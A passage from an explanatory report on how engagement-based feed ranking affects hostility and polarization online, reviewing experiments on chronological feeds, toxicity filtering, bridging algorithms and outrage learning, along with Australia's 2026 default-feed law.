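People with the engagement-based feed also came to believe that others in their network were more hostile to the opposing party. They became worse at estimating what others considered acceptable, but the two accounts of the study differ on the direction of the error. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, while Kellogg Insight reports that users thought others were less tolerant of toxicity than they were. Brady's explanation fits the Kellogg Insight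 version. He says toxic posts often start fights, and someone who sees the fights may conclude that most people disapprove.

The experiment was not well suited to measuring changes in people's own hostility. Reviewers of the plan warned that about 530 people per feed was too few. One noted that the plan aimed to detect effects of 0.10 SD, but an earlier experiment with 17,635 people had found effects on affective polarization of only 0.03 to 0.06 SD. The final sample was larger than planned but still far too small to reliably detect effects of that size. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may differ on other platforms.

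### What individual assignment leaves out

The engagement-based feed did not significantly change what people on Bluesky posted, liked or shared. The experiment changed what participants read, but how well their own posts did still depended mostly on people outside the experiment. The result therefore seems to be only weak evidence against the claim that engagement ranking changes a platform's culture by teaching people to post more outrage.

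The same limit applies to all three studies. Suppose Y(a, b) is the amount of hostility a user sees when that user has feed a and everyone else has feed b. Let C stand for the chronological feed and R for the ranked one. An experiment that assigns individuals measures:

Y(C, R) − Y(R, R)

A rule that moved everyone to the chronological feed would have this effect:

Y(C, C) − Y(R, R)

The two differ by the system-wide effect, Y(C, C) − Y(C, R), which is the effect on a person who already has the chronological feed when everyone else switches to it. No participant experiences a platform where everyone has the chronological feed, so a larger sample of individuals would not help to measure this effect.

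The size of the gap depends on how posters respond. If researchers gave a chronological feed to 20,000 of a platform's 200 million users, a political commentator with 10,000 followers would have, on average, one follower in the experiment. If angry posts had been bringing the commentator thousands of extra views, they would still bring nearly all of them, so the commentator would have no reason to tone them down. If all 200 million users switched, those extra views could disappear. The commentator might then write differently or post less often, which would change what even users who already had a chronological feed see.

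Individual experiments may therefore understate the benefits of abandoning engagement ranking, but they could also overstate them. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, so a platform that gave one to everybody would reward people for posting all day. Guess and colleagues found that users spent less time on Facebook without ranking. If everyone cut back, posts would receive fewer replies, and some people might stop posting while the most committed partisans continued.

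As in Twitter's long-running comparison, people with chronological feeds can see posts that people with ranked feeds have reposted, which makes the two groups more alike.

Experimenters can assign whole communities instead of individuals, so that most of a person's audience gets the same kind of feed. This is difficult on a platform where people follow strangers around the world. When a company changes the ranking for everyone, as Facebook did in 2018, there is no comparison group. The political parties that complained about that change experienced a system-wide effect, if their accounts were right, but nobody could observe the same parties under the old ranking over the same period.

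### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia plans to require platforms to ask new and existing users whether they want their default feed to show personalized recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow. The prime minister and the communications minister announced the plan in September 2026 in *My feed, My Way* (Albanese and Wells, 2026). Some accounts, including *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026), describe it as a move to chronological defaults, but the proposal is weaker because it lets users choose their default.

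The government called this a "neutral choice", according to FBC News' *Choice, not censorship* (2026). The Greens, a minor party, wanted platforms to get explicit consent before showing anyone algorithmic content, Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* reports. Most experts also preferred an opt-in rule, according to Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026).

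Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which includes the measure, on November 25, 2026. The Senate voted 36 to 23 for it after a deal with the Greens, and the House of Representatives voted 97 to 43 (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*). Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the act "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election.

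The choice is not yet available. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports a 12-month transition for the wider law. The government is still consulting on the rules for which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work. A company that breaches the duty of care could face a fine of A$109.2 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

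The plan also does not specify how a platform should order the posts from followed accounts. All three experiments used a comparison feed that put the newest posts first. An Australian platform might remove strangers' posts but keep ranking the rest by predicted engagement. None of the experiments tested that arrangement, and it could still push the angriest posts from followed accounts to the top.

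If platforms offer a chronological feed, the Facebook results suggest that Australians who choose it will spend less time on social media and see less incivility, but perhaps more untrustworthy content. The X results suggest that their opinions will not change much in the first weeks, because they will still follow accounts they found through the algorithm. New users may benefit more, since they can choose whom to follow before a ranked feed influences them, but the X experiment did not test this because it recruited existing users.

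It is hard to predict how many people would choose the followed-accounts feed. About a quarter of the participants on X had already chosen the chronological feed, although it was not the default. A mandatory prompt would probably reach people who had never looked for the setting, but many may still prefer recommendations. If most do, posters will have little reason to change what they write. Even if most Australians chose the followed-accounts feed, posters with large audiences abroad would still benefit from writing what the ranking rewards there.

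The effects will also be hard to measure, because people who choose one feed will differ from those who choose the other. It would help if platforms sent the prompt to some cities several months before others, because researchers could then compare what people in the two groups of cities saw and posted.

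## Experiments that hide or demote hostile posts

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes the topics and accounts people see as well as the amount of hostility. To isolate the effect of hostility, researchers can leave the platform's ranking in place and hide or move only the hostile posts. This also tests the commercial claim that hostile posts raise engagement. If they do, people should use the platform less when those posts are hidden or moved down.

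### Changing a feed without the platform's help

Outside researchers usually hide or demote posts with a browser extension that volunteers install. The platform sends its usual selection of posts, and the extension passes their text to the researchers' server for scoring. It then hides or reorders posts on the volunteer's screen. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study's extension took a median of 0.4 seconds to hide a toxic post on Twitter, often before the user had scrolled to it.

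Extensions do not work in phone apps, where most social media use takes place. The researchers recruited that experiment's volunteers on computers, but the volunteers still did about 40% of their Twitter and Facebook browsing on other devices. People who let researchers record their browsing may also differ from other users. An extension can work only with posts that the platform sends to participants or that the researchers supply. It also changes only the participants' feeds, so posters have no reason to change what they write.

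### Six weeks with fewer toxic posts

In July 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 742 people to use a browser extension, mostly through Twitter advertisements aimed at Americans. The recruitment material said the extension might improve their experience by changing page content, but did not mention toxicity. After two weeks of recording, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half the participants.

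The researchers scored English text with Detoxify, an open-source classifier similar to Perspective, and hid anything above 0.3. At that score, about three in ten people would call a comment toxic. The extension hid 6.6% of the posts and comments the platforms offered, which cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

The table gives the effects over the next six weeks, compared with the group whose feeds stayed the same. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

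| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | −1.3 minutes (−9%) | No clear change | −0.6 minutes (−7%) |
| Visits per day | No clear change | −1.4 (−24%) | −0.9 (−22%) |
| Ads offered per day | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.6 (−6%), borderline | Not measured |
| Comment sections opened per day | −0.6 (−24%) | −0.6 (−13%) | Not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts and comments | −30% | −25% | No clear change |

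Toxicity therefore seems to increase ad revenue, though not by much per person. A Facebook user who sees 2.3 fewer ads a day misses about 97 over six weeks. At the 2022 price the researchers cite, $6.72 per thousand ads, Facebook would lose about 65 cents. But those ads were more than a quarter of what participants normally saw on Facebook in their browsers, and a similar percentage loss across a whole platform would be serious.

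Hiding toxic posts had little clear effect on how often people liked or posted things, but a clearer effect on private behaviour, such as opening the comments. This may be because people want to read a quarrel without publicly endorsing either side.

These estimates are less certain than they appear in the table. An index of nine engagement measures fell by 0.054 SD, but the researchers added several of those measures after registering their plans. The narrower index they had originally planned fell by 0.032 SD. With a more cautious calculation of the margin of error, the fall in the broader index across all platforms just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the fall on Facebook still met it.

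Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other social media and messaging sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly on other social networks such as Reddit. The estimated losses on the three platforms where it hid toxic posts add up to about 2.3 minutes a day, so people seem to have moved most of that time to the other sites. If only one company removes toxic posts, it could therefore lose users' time to its rivals. It would probably lose less if the rivals had to do the same.

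People also wrote less toxic posts and comments when they saw less toxicity. This supports the claim that hostility spreads, but it doesn't show that anyone's standards changed, because people who see fewer insults have fewer to reply to in kind. In a survey at the end, participants with cleaner feeds rated the toxicity of seven sample posts about the same as the others did, though only about half of all participants answered it.

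If everyone on a platform had such a filter, the effects would probably compound. If the filter hid 73% of the toxicity and people responded by writing posts that were 25% less toxic, users would see about 20% of the original toxicity, instead of the 27% that filtering alone would leave.

### Why people click on hostile posts

The drop in engagement might have come from hiding posts of any kind, toxic or not, because platforms choose posts to hold attention. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out that a 2023 experiment by Brendan Nyhan and others reduced like-minded content on Facebook without reducing the time people spent there. In their own experiment, hiding toxic posts barely changed the mix of topics in people's feeds.

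A survey experiment with 4,120 Americans provided a more direct test. Participants practised transcribing social media posts for a possible paid task. Some saw a post declaring hatred of Black people, while others saw the same post with "Mondays" in place of the racial group. In another pair of posts, one contained a profane insult and the other said "You are very misguided." Everyone could click to see three comments under the post, but they received no extra pay for doing so.

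Toxic posts raised the share of people who clicked by 6.1 percentage points, from an overall average of 34%. The hateful post raised it by 9.4 points and the profane post by 2.8 points, though the increase for the profane post was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute the clicks to curiosity, although they did not measure it.

More clicks did not mean that people liked what they saw. Participants who saw the hateful version of the practice posts gave them an average entertainment score of 24 out of 100, compared with 35 among those who saw the version about Mondays. Those who saw the hateful version also asked for 62 cents more to transcribe 100 similar posts, on top of an average of about $13, though this difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out a pilot group. The profane insult raised the entertainment score from 34 to 39 and did not affect how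 much pay participants asked for.

A platform that counts clicks would treat the hateful post as a success even though people found it less entertaining. But people may enjoy some of the posts that a toxicity filter removes. Classifiers that respond mainly to wording treat both kinds of post similarly.

### Moving partisan hostility up or down on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. The experiment targeted political hostility instead of rude language. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four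 of them. Such posts made up about 11% of participants' feeds at the start.

After three days of normal use, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people. For others, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
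| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using X (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using X (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The researchers compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States. That is a lot for one week, but the estimates are imprecise, with a margin of error for the improvement that runs from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The survey at the end no longer showed the changes in anger and sadness, and nobody knows how long the changes in warmth lasted.

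This seems to conflict with the Facebook and Instagram experiments by Guess and colleagues, in which a chronological feed did not change people's feelings about the parties. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, argues that the results are compatible because changing the political mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. The X experiment also took place in the middle of a campaign and excluded people who saw very little political content, so its participants had feeds full of politics.

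In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a 2024 preprint of the study, Piccardi and colleagues report no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. They also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Because a third of the political posts in these feeds were hostile, an algorithm could increase hostility on X simply by favouring politics.

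### Promoting posts that bridge divides

A platform can promote better posts instead of hiding the worst ones. Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to groups who usually disagree. Suppose that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans would approve of post A, while 40% of each party would approve of post B. If the parties are equally large, A has more support overall, 45% against 40%. A simple bridging rule could rank each post by its approval in the less favourable group, which would put B above A, 40% against 10%.

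Such a rule rewards users for persuading people outside their own side. It could also bury a minority's justified complaint if the majority doesn't want to hear it.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested several versions of this idea. They chose three ranking algorithms through a competition, added two of their own, and randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five or to a control group. An extension changed participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The table shows each algorithm's effect on affective polarization, which the researchers measured with feeling thermometers and questions about friendship with people from the other party.

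| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
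| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 SD |

On average, the five algorithms reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, far below the usual threshold for a small effect. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler toward their own. The result is therefore not directly comparable with the 2.1-degree rise in warmth toward opponents in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment.

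The estimates for all five algorithms pointed in the same direction, which makes a chance result less likely. But Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes and found significant changes in three. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The polarization result barely passed that threshold. The algorithms had no significant effect on empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, knowledge of the news or well-being.

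Promoting constructive language had a significant effect only in the version that also demoted toxic posts. The two versions did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that demotion is necessary. Add News reduced polarization without demoting any posts, though it didn't improve people's knowledge of the news.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 SD. Most of this decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike having their assumptions challenged, and that the added posts may have displaced ones they valued. The version that demoted toxic posts did not significantly worsen people's experiences.

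### A possible cost to mental health

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues used an extension to hide nearly all toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. They analysed surveys from 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 SD compared with the control group, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

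For part of the control group, the researchers hid a similar number of randomly chosen posts, and these people's symptoms did not get significantly worse. The harm therefore seems to come from losing toxic posts. Loneliness also rose by 0.34 SD when toxic posts were hidden, though that estimate comes from a smaller group. The effect on symptoms was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts by ordinary users rather than public figures and organizations. Toxic political posts that clearly favoured one party usually favoured the reader's own. People may have lost touch with what their friends and allies were arguing about.

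The finding needs replication. Stray and colleagues' much larger experiment found no effect on well-being, although it mostly reordered, replaced or added posts. The earlier experiment that hid toxic posts also found no significant effect on well-being, but only 384 people answered its final survey. None of these studies measured the benefits to the targets of abuse. The researchers who found the harm still support moderation, and suggest putting warnings on toxic posts or letting users choose how much to filter.

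### How much engagement a calmer feed costs

The engagement results seem contradictory partly because the experiments made very different changes. Kalra (2025) replaced personalized ranking with random selection on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, in an experiment with 8 million users. This reduced exposure to toxic posts by 27% but also reduced overall use by 35%. Removing all personalization reduces use far more than removing hostile posts does, because it also removes much of what people came for.

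| Experiment | Change to the feed | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Kalra | Random posts | −35% overall |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Toxic posts hidden | Facebook −1.3 minutes a day, YouTube −0.6, no clear change in time on Twitter |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Partisan hostility moved up or down | No clear change on X |
| Stray and colleagues | Constructive posts or news promoted | Facebook −0.37 minutes a day, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 |

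The effect on time spent also seems to depend on the platform. Time on Facebook fell in both of the experiments that included it. None of the three experiments on Twitter or X found a significant overall loss of time there, and one found a gain, although hiding toxic posts did reduce visits to Twitter.

Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms do not always have to choose between what is good for society and good for business. If Facebook already ranks posts very effectively for time spent, almost any change will reduce that time. X's ranking may have been less effective, in which case a change could both improve the feed and increase use. Even on X, however, Diverse Approval, the algorithm closest to the simple bridging rule, reduced time spent, while the estimates for the other four algorithms were positive.

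The result from Piccardi and colleagues is weak evidence that showing people fewer hostile posts doesn't reduce engagement. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of the posts they saw, compared with 5.0% in the control group, and reposted 0.5%, compared with 0.7%. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a drop in engagement large enough to matter to a company.

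The evidence is consistent with a modest trade-off that depends on the method. Hiding every post above a low toxicity threshold removes some that people enjoy or can't resist. Demoting posts and supplying good replacements appears to have a smaller downside. Northwestern University reported that the Bluesky feed limiting extreme accounts reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable.

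### When the algorithm learns from the remedy

When a platform changes its feed, it also changes the data that its recommender learns from. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to discourage late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. The researchers compared randomly chosen users who got the boosted videos with users who did not.

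The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the week it ran. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos because it rarely showed them any. When the campaign put celebrities in their feeds, these users watched, and the recommender learned to show them related videos. The researchers did find that recommendations shifted toward related content. The campaign's novelty might explain the first week's results, but it is a less convincing explanation for later weeks.

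This mechanism applies to hostile posts as well as to sleep and celebrities. If a platform demotes hostile posts, its recommender will learn from how people respond to whatever replaces them. It might select calmer posts that people like, which would reduce the loss of engagement over time. It might also select other material that holds their attention, such as contempt phrased politely enough to get past a toxicity classifier.

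The extension experiments could not easily detect either outcome. In the 2022 experiment, the extension hid toxic content on the user's screen, but the platforms kept sending those users as much of it as everyone else, and the algorithms showed no sign of adapting. A platform that made the same change itself would need to measure hostility and usage for weeks or months, because the first results might not last.

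## How rewards change what people post

The experiments that hid or demoted hostile posts could not test how the writers of those posts adapt. Engagement ranking can change a platform's culture only if hostile posts attract more attention than other posts and people respond to that attention by writing more of them.

### Which posts people share

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted "moral-emotional" words such as "hate", which appear in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional ones. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets. Positive words were also associated with more retweets in the tweets about same-sex marriage, which Twitter users mostly discussed in positive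 terms at the time. Each positive moral-emotional word in those tweets was associated with 92% more retweets, and each negative one with 13% fewer.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the result from the original data but did not find it reliably elsewhere. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of six other collections of tweets, on subjects from Covid-19 to Brexit. When the researchers added the original study's controls to their analysis of those two, the effect disappeared in one.

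They also tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The number of those letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections. In five, it was a better predictor than the number of moral-emotional words. This may be partly because longer tweets contain more of every letter. Still, the test shows how easily a very large dataset can produce a meaningless correlation that is statistically significant.

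*Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) then reported a preregistered replication. Across 849,266 messages, each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more sharing. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave an average of 12%, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%. The original correlation was therefore probably real but overestimated. The objection about the letters still partly holds, because pooling correlations cannot show that the words cause the sharing.

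Word lists may also be too crude. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), which is unfinished work, used a language model to identify moral content in the nine collections from the 2017 and 2021 studies. Moral content predicted more retweets in seven of them, and the increase was often much larger than the one found with word lists. But the study measured moral content in general, including posts with no emotional language. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025), a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people framed an issue around individuals, but that the effect weakened or reversed when the issue was how institutions govern.

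Naming the other political side predicts sharing more strongly. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) examined 2.73 million Facebook posts and tweets by US news outlets and members of Congress. The table shows how shares changed with each additional word of a given kind.

| Kind of word | Change in shares per word |
|---|---|
| Refers to the opposing political side | +67% |
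| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| Refers to the author's own side | No clear change |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

The increase for words about the other side was 99% for politicians and 41% for news outlets. The increase remained when the researchers counted only general labels such as "leftist" or "Republican", so Donald Trump's fame cannot explain it.

Posts that mention the out-group don't always attack it. One of the most shared posts in the data simply announced that Trump had been impeached. But each out-group word was also associated with more than twice as many angry reactions on Facebook, so many of these posts evidently made readers angry, whatever their tone.

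Solidarity with one's own side, rather than hostility, sometimes drives engagement. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (2025) examines 62,118 Facebook posts by politicians, commentators and partisan media from July 2024, and finds this pattern after a gunman shot Trump and after Joe Biden left the presidential race.

### What share counts leave out

A share count combines the behaviour of people with the behaviour of the algorithm:

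shares = views × share rate

Suppose an ordinary post gets 10,000 views and 1% of viewers share it, for 100 shares. A hostile post could get 150 shares because 1.5% of its 10,000 viewers share it, or because the algorithm shows it to 15,000 people and 1% of them share it. Rathje and colleagues had only the totals, and they say it is unclear how much the platforms' algorithms contributed. The two causes also reinforce each other, since an algorithm that predicts sharing will give more views to posts that people tend to share.

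People may be less drawn to hostility than engagement totals suggest. In the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones.

A writer finds 150 shares equally rewarding whatever caused them. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, though, because a chronological feed would remove the extra 5,000 views but not the higher share rate.

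### Learning from likes

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people post more outrage after others reward it. The study used 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. About half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 US Supreme Court confirmation hearings. The rest, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane in 2017.

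The researchers trained a classifier to detect outrage using 26,000 labelled tweets. A tweet counted as outrage if it responded to a perceived moral wrong with feelings such as anger or disgust, and blamed someone or called for punishment. The researchers then compared the likes and shares that a user's outraged tweets received on one day with the number of outraged tweets the user posted the next day. They adjusted for how often the user tweeted, how many followers the user had, the user's outrage in the previous week and the feedback on the user's other tweets.

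When the likes and shares users received for outrage doubled, for example from 5 to 10, they expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day, or about one extra outraged tweet for every 40. Brady and colleagues argue that this small effect could add up over time, or matter more for people with large followings. The effect was weaker among users with a longer history of tweeting, perhaps because they had already learned which tweets drew likes and shares.

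The proposed mechanism is reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error process that some recommender systems also use. In a standard version, a person expects a certain reward from an action and updates that expectation after each attempt:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward − old expectation)

Here α is the learning rate. If it is 0.1, someone who expects 5 likes for an angry tweet and gets 10 will expect 5.5 next time. The gap between the reward and the expectation, called the prediction error, drives learning, so people should respond to feedback that surprises them. The Twitter data partly support this. Users in both groups expressed more outrage after getting more feedback than their average for the past week. After disappointing feedback, the Kavanaugh group expressed less outrage, but the United group showed no reliable change.

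*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021) found a similar pattern in four large datasets and in an experiment that varied how often participants received rewards. The experiment measured how quickly people posted, not whether they became more hostile.

Because tweet histories cannot show that likes caused the outrage, Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a simulated network. Some saw nine outraged tweets and three neutral ones, while others saw only neutral tweets. In each of 30 rounds, they then chose an outraged or a neutral tweet to post, trying to collect as many likes as possible.

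In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average. Before receiving any likes, people in the outraged network chose outraged tweets by odds of about five to one, while those in the neutral network chose neutral tweets by 1.7 to one. Both groups chose outrage more often as they received likes. The change was larger in the neutral network, probably because people in the outraged network had already seen what was popular.

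In the second experiment, tweets that fit the network's norm earned more likes, and people in the neutral network learned to choose neutral tweets. The same learning can encourage calm posting if calm posts earn the likes. But the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect likes and had them choose between other people's tweets. The experiments show that people can learn what earns likes, but they don't measure how much people care about likes when arguing for something they believe.

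### Other explanations for the outrage

The Twitter data also showed that users with more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after the researchers adjusted for the users' own ideology. People may be copying the norms around them, or, as Brady and colleagues acknowledge, angry people may be choosing to connect with other angry people.

*From toxicity to conformity* (Alvisi, Popa and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by comparing the same people in different communities. The researchers used about 500 million Telegram messages and selected users who had sent at least 100 in each of two or more group chats. These users tended to be more toxic in the more toxic chats. A fixed hostile temperament cannot explain that difference, but the topic might, since someone may swear in a chat about politics and be polite in one about gardening.

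Telegram makes little use of recommendations, and users mostly choose which chats to join. Hostile norms can evidently take hold without engagement-based ranking, so a decline in a platform's culture does not by itself prove that ranking caused it.

Events outside a platform can also make people angrier. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, found that offline events drove every major shift in political hostility on Twitter during the US election year of 2020. If a scandal breaks on Monday and gets worse on Tuesday, angry tweets may earn more likes on Monday and become more common on Tuesday even if no one learned from the likes. Brady and colleagues' outrage results held after they adjusted for events that affected everyone on a given day, but this adjustment could miss events that mattered only to some users.

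The two explanations are compatible. Rasmussen and Petersen found that the most hostile and like-minded networks magnified divisive events, and that these events also drew in people who were not already inclined to be hostile.

Personality matters too. *Social media users experience more political hostility* (2026), a survey across many countries, reports that the same status-driven people are hostile online and face to face. The survey relies on self-reports and does not establish causes. If it is right, a platform may affect how often such people show their hostility more than whether they are hostile.

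The field experiments on Bluesky and with toxicity filters left the rewards for participants' own posts mostly unchanged, so they do not settle whether those rewards change what people post. A direct test would randomly vary how much attention real users get for outrage, then track what they post over several months.

### A loud minority

A few active accounts can shape a platform's tone even if most people never learn to post outrage. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) compared public beliefs with data from Reddit, a site of topic-based forums. Only 3.1% of active accounts had posted a severely toxic comment over 18 months, but those accounts produced a third of all Reddit content, including their harmless comments. Across three studies, 1,090 Americans guessed that about 42% of accounts had posted such a comment.

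The size of this minority depends heavily on the definition of toxicity. The 3.1% figure comes from a strict cut-off of 0.9 on Perspective's severe-toxicity score.

| Cut-off score | Accounts with at least one severely toxic comment |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 20.6% |
| 0.6 | 29.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.1% |

At the loosest cut-off, a third of accounts had posted at least one such comment, and the public's guess was only about eight percentage points too high. Part of the concentration also comes from differences in how much accounts comment, because an account with 1,000 comments has had many more chances to post one that meets the cut-off than an account with ten.

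When 185 participants sorted sample comments, they were good at identifying the ones the classifier had called severely toxic, yet all but eight overestimated how many accounts posted such comments. Misunderstanding the definition therefore does not explain their overestimates. They seem to notice the amount of abuse without realizing that few people write it.

Readers also overestimate how angry writers are. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they felt about tweets they had just posted, and found that readers perceived more outrage than the writers reported. The gap was larger among people who spent more time learning about politics on social media. In the experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage also led people to believe that whole groups were more hostile and extreme.

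The psychologist Jay Van Bavel, who worked on several of the studies of outrage and sharing, argues in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026) that social media distorts public opinion by amplifying a small set of extreme voices. His view contrasts with that of a Facebook vice-president, who said in 2020 that the site held a mirror up to society. If people follow the norms they see, as they did in the outrage experiments, a loud minority could make hostility seem normal and so encourage more of it.

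Correcting the mistake helps to some extent. Lee and colleagues told some participants the true figures, while others read about the history of Reddit. Those who learned the figures felt more positive and saw less moral decline in the country, but they were no less cynical about other people and no more trusting.

Hostility may also affect who speaks. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, placed 520 Americans in six private Reddit communities to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. People who found the discussions toxic were more likely to stay silent. But among those who commented, people who perceived more toxicity commented more. This fits the claim that hostility drives some people away and leaves behind those who can tolerate or enjoy it.

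The researchers also tested two remedies. Paying people $2 for each day they commented spread participation more evenly, but reminding them to be civil did not. Neither reduced toxicity, though there was very little of it to begin with. As in the Twitter data, feedback was correlated with later activity. People whose comments earned upvotes commented more the next day.

### Exploiting the ranking on purpose

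Ordinary users may learn what attracts attention without noticing that they are learning it. People who post for money or political influence can learn faster by copying posts that have already gone viral. Outrage suits them because a post that provokes it does not have to be accurate to spread. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) analysed more than a million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets, and found that misinformation sources evoked more outrage than trustworthy ones.

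An internal Facebook study from October 2019 documented how well copying could work for troll farms, organized groups that post under false identities. Karen Hao reported on the study in *MIT Technology Review* in 2021. The troll farms' pages reached about 140 million Americans a month. Three quarters of those people had never followed any of the pages, but Facebook's ranking had put the posts in their feeds. Troll farms ran all 15 of the most popular pages aimed at Christian Americans and 10 of the top 15 aimed at African Americans.

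Reach can exaggerate influence, because one view is enough to count a person as reached. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *What public discourse gets wrong about social media misinformation*, posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election. But they made up only about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their feeds, or one post in 25,000. The 140 million figure has the same weakness, although the troll farms' hold on the largest pages suggests that some communities saw far more of their posts than others.

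In July 2023, X began sharing advertising revenue with popular paying subscribers. At first, the payments depended on ads shown among the replies to a creator's posts, so a post that started a furious argument could earn its author money directly. In November 2024, X began basing payments on engagement from other paying subscribers instead. This ended the special reward for replies, but creators could still earn money by provoking a reaction.

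The BBC reported in October 2024 that dozens of X accounts were sharing one another's posts about the US election, including false claims and AI-generated images. Some of the users said they earned from a few hundred to several thousand dollars from X. These figures are self-reported, and some of the users might have posted the same things without being paid.

In November 2025, X started to show where accounts are based. Users quickly found popular accounts that posed as American supporters of Trump but appeared to operate from Eastern Europe, Africa or South Asia. The labels can be wrong because software can disguise a user's location, and they do not show whether the people running an account want money or political influence.

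In March 2026, X also said it would suspend creators from revenue sharing for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that AI had made them.

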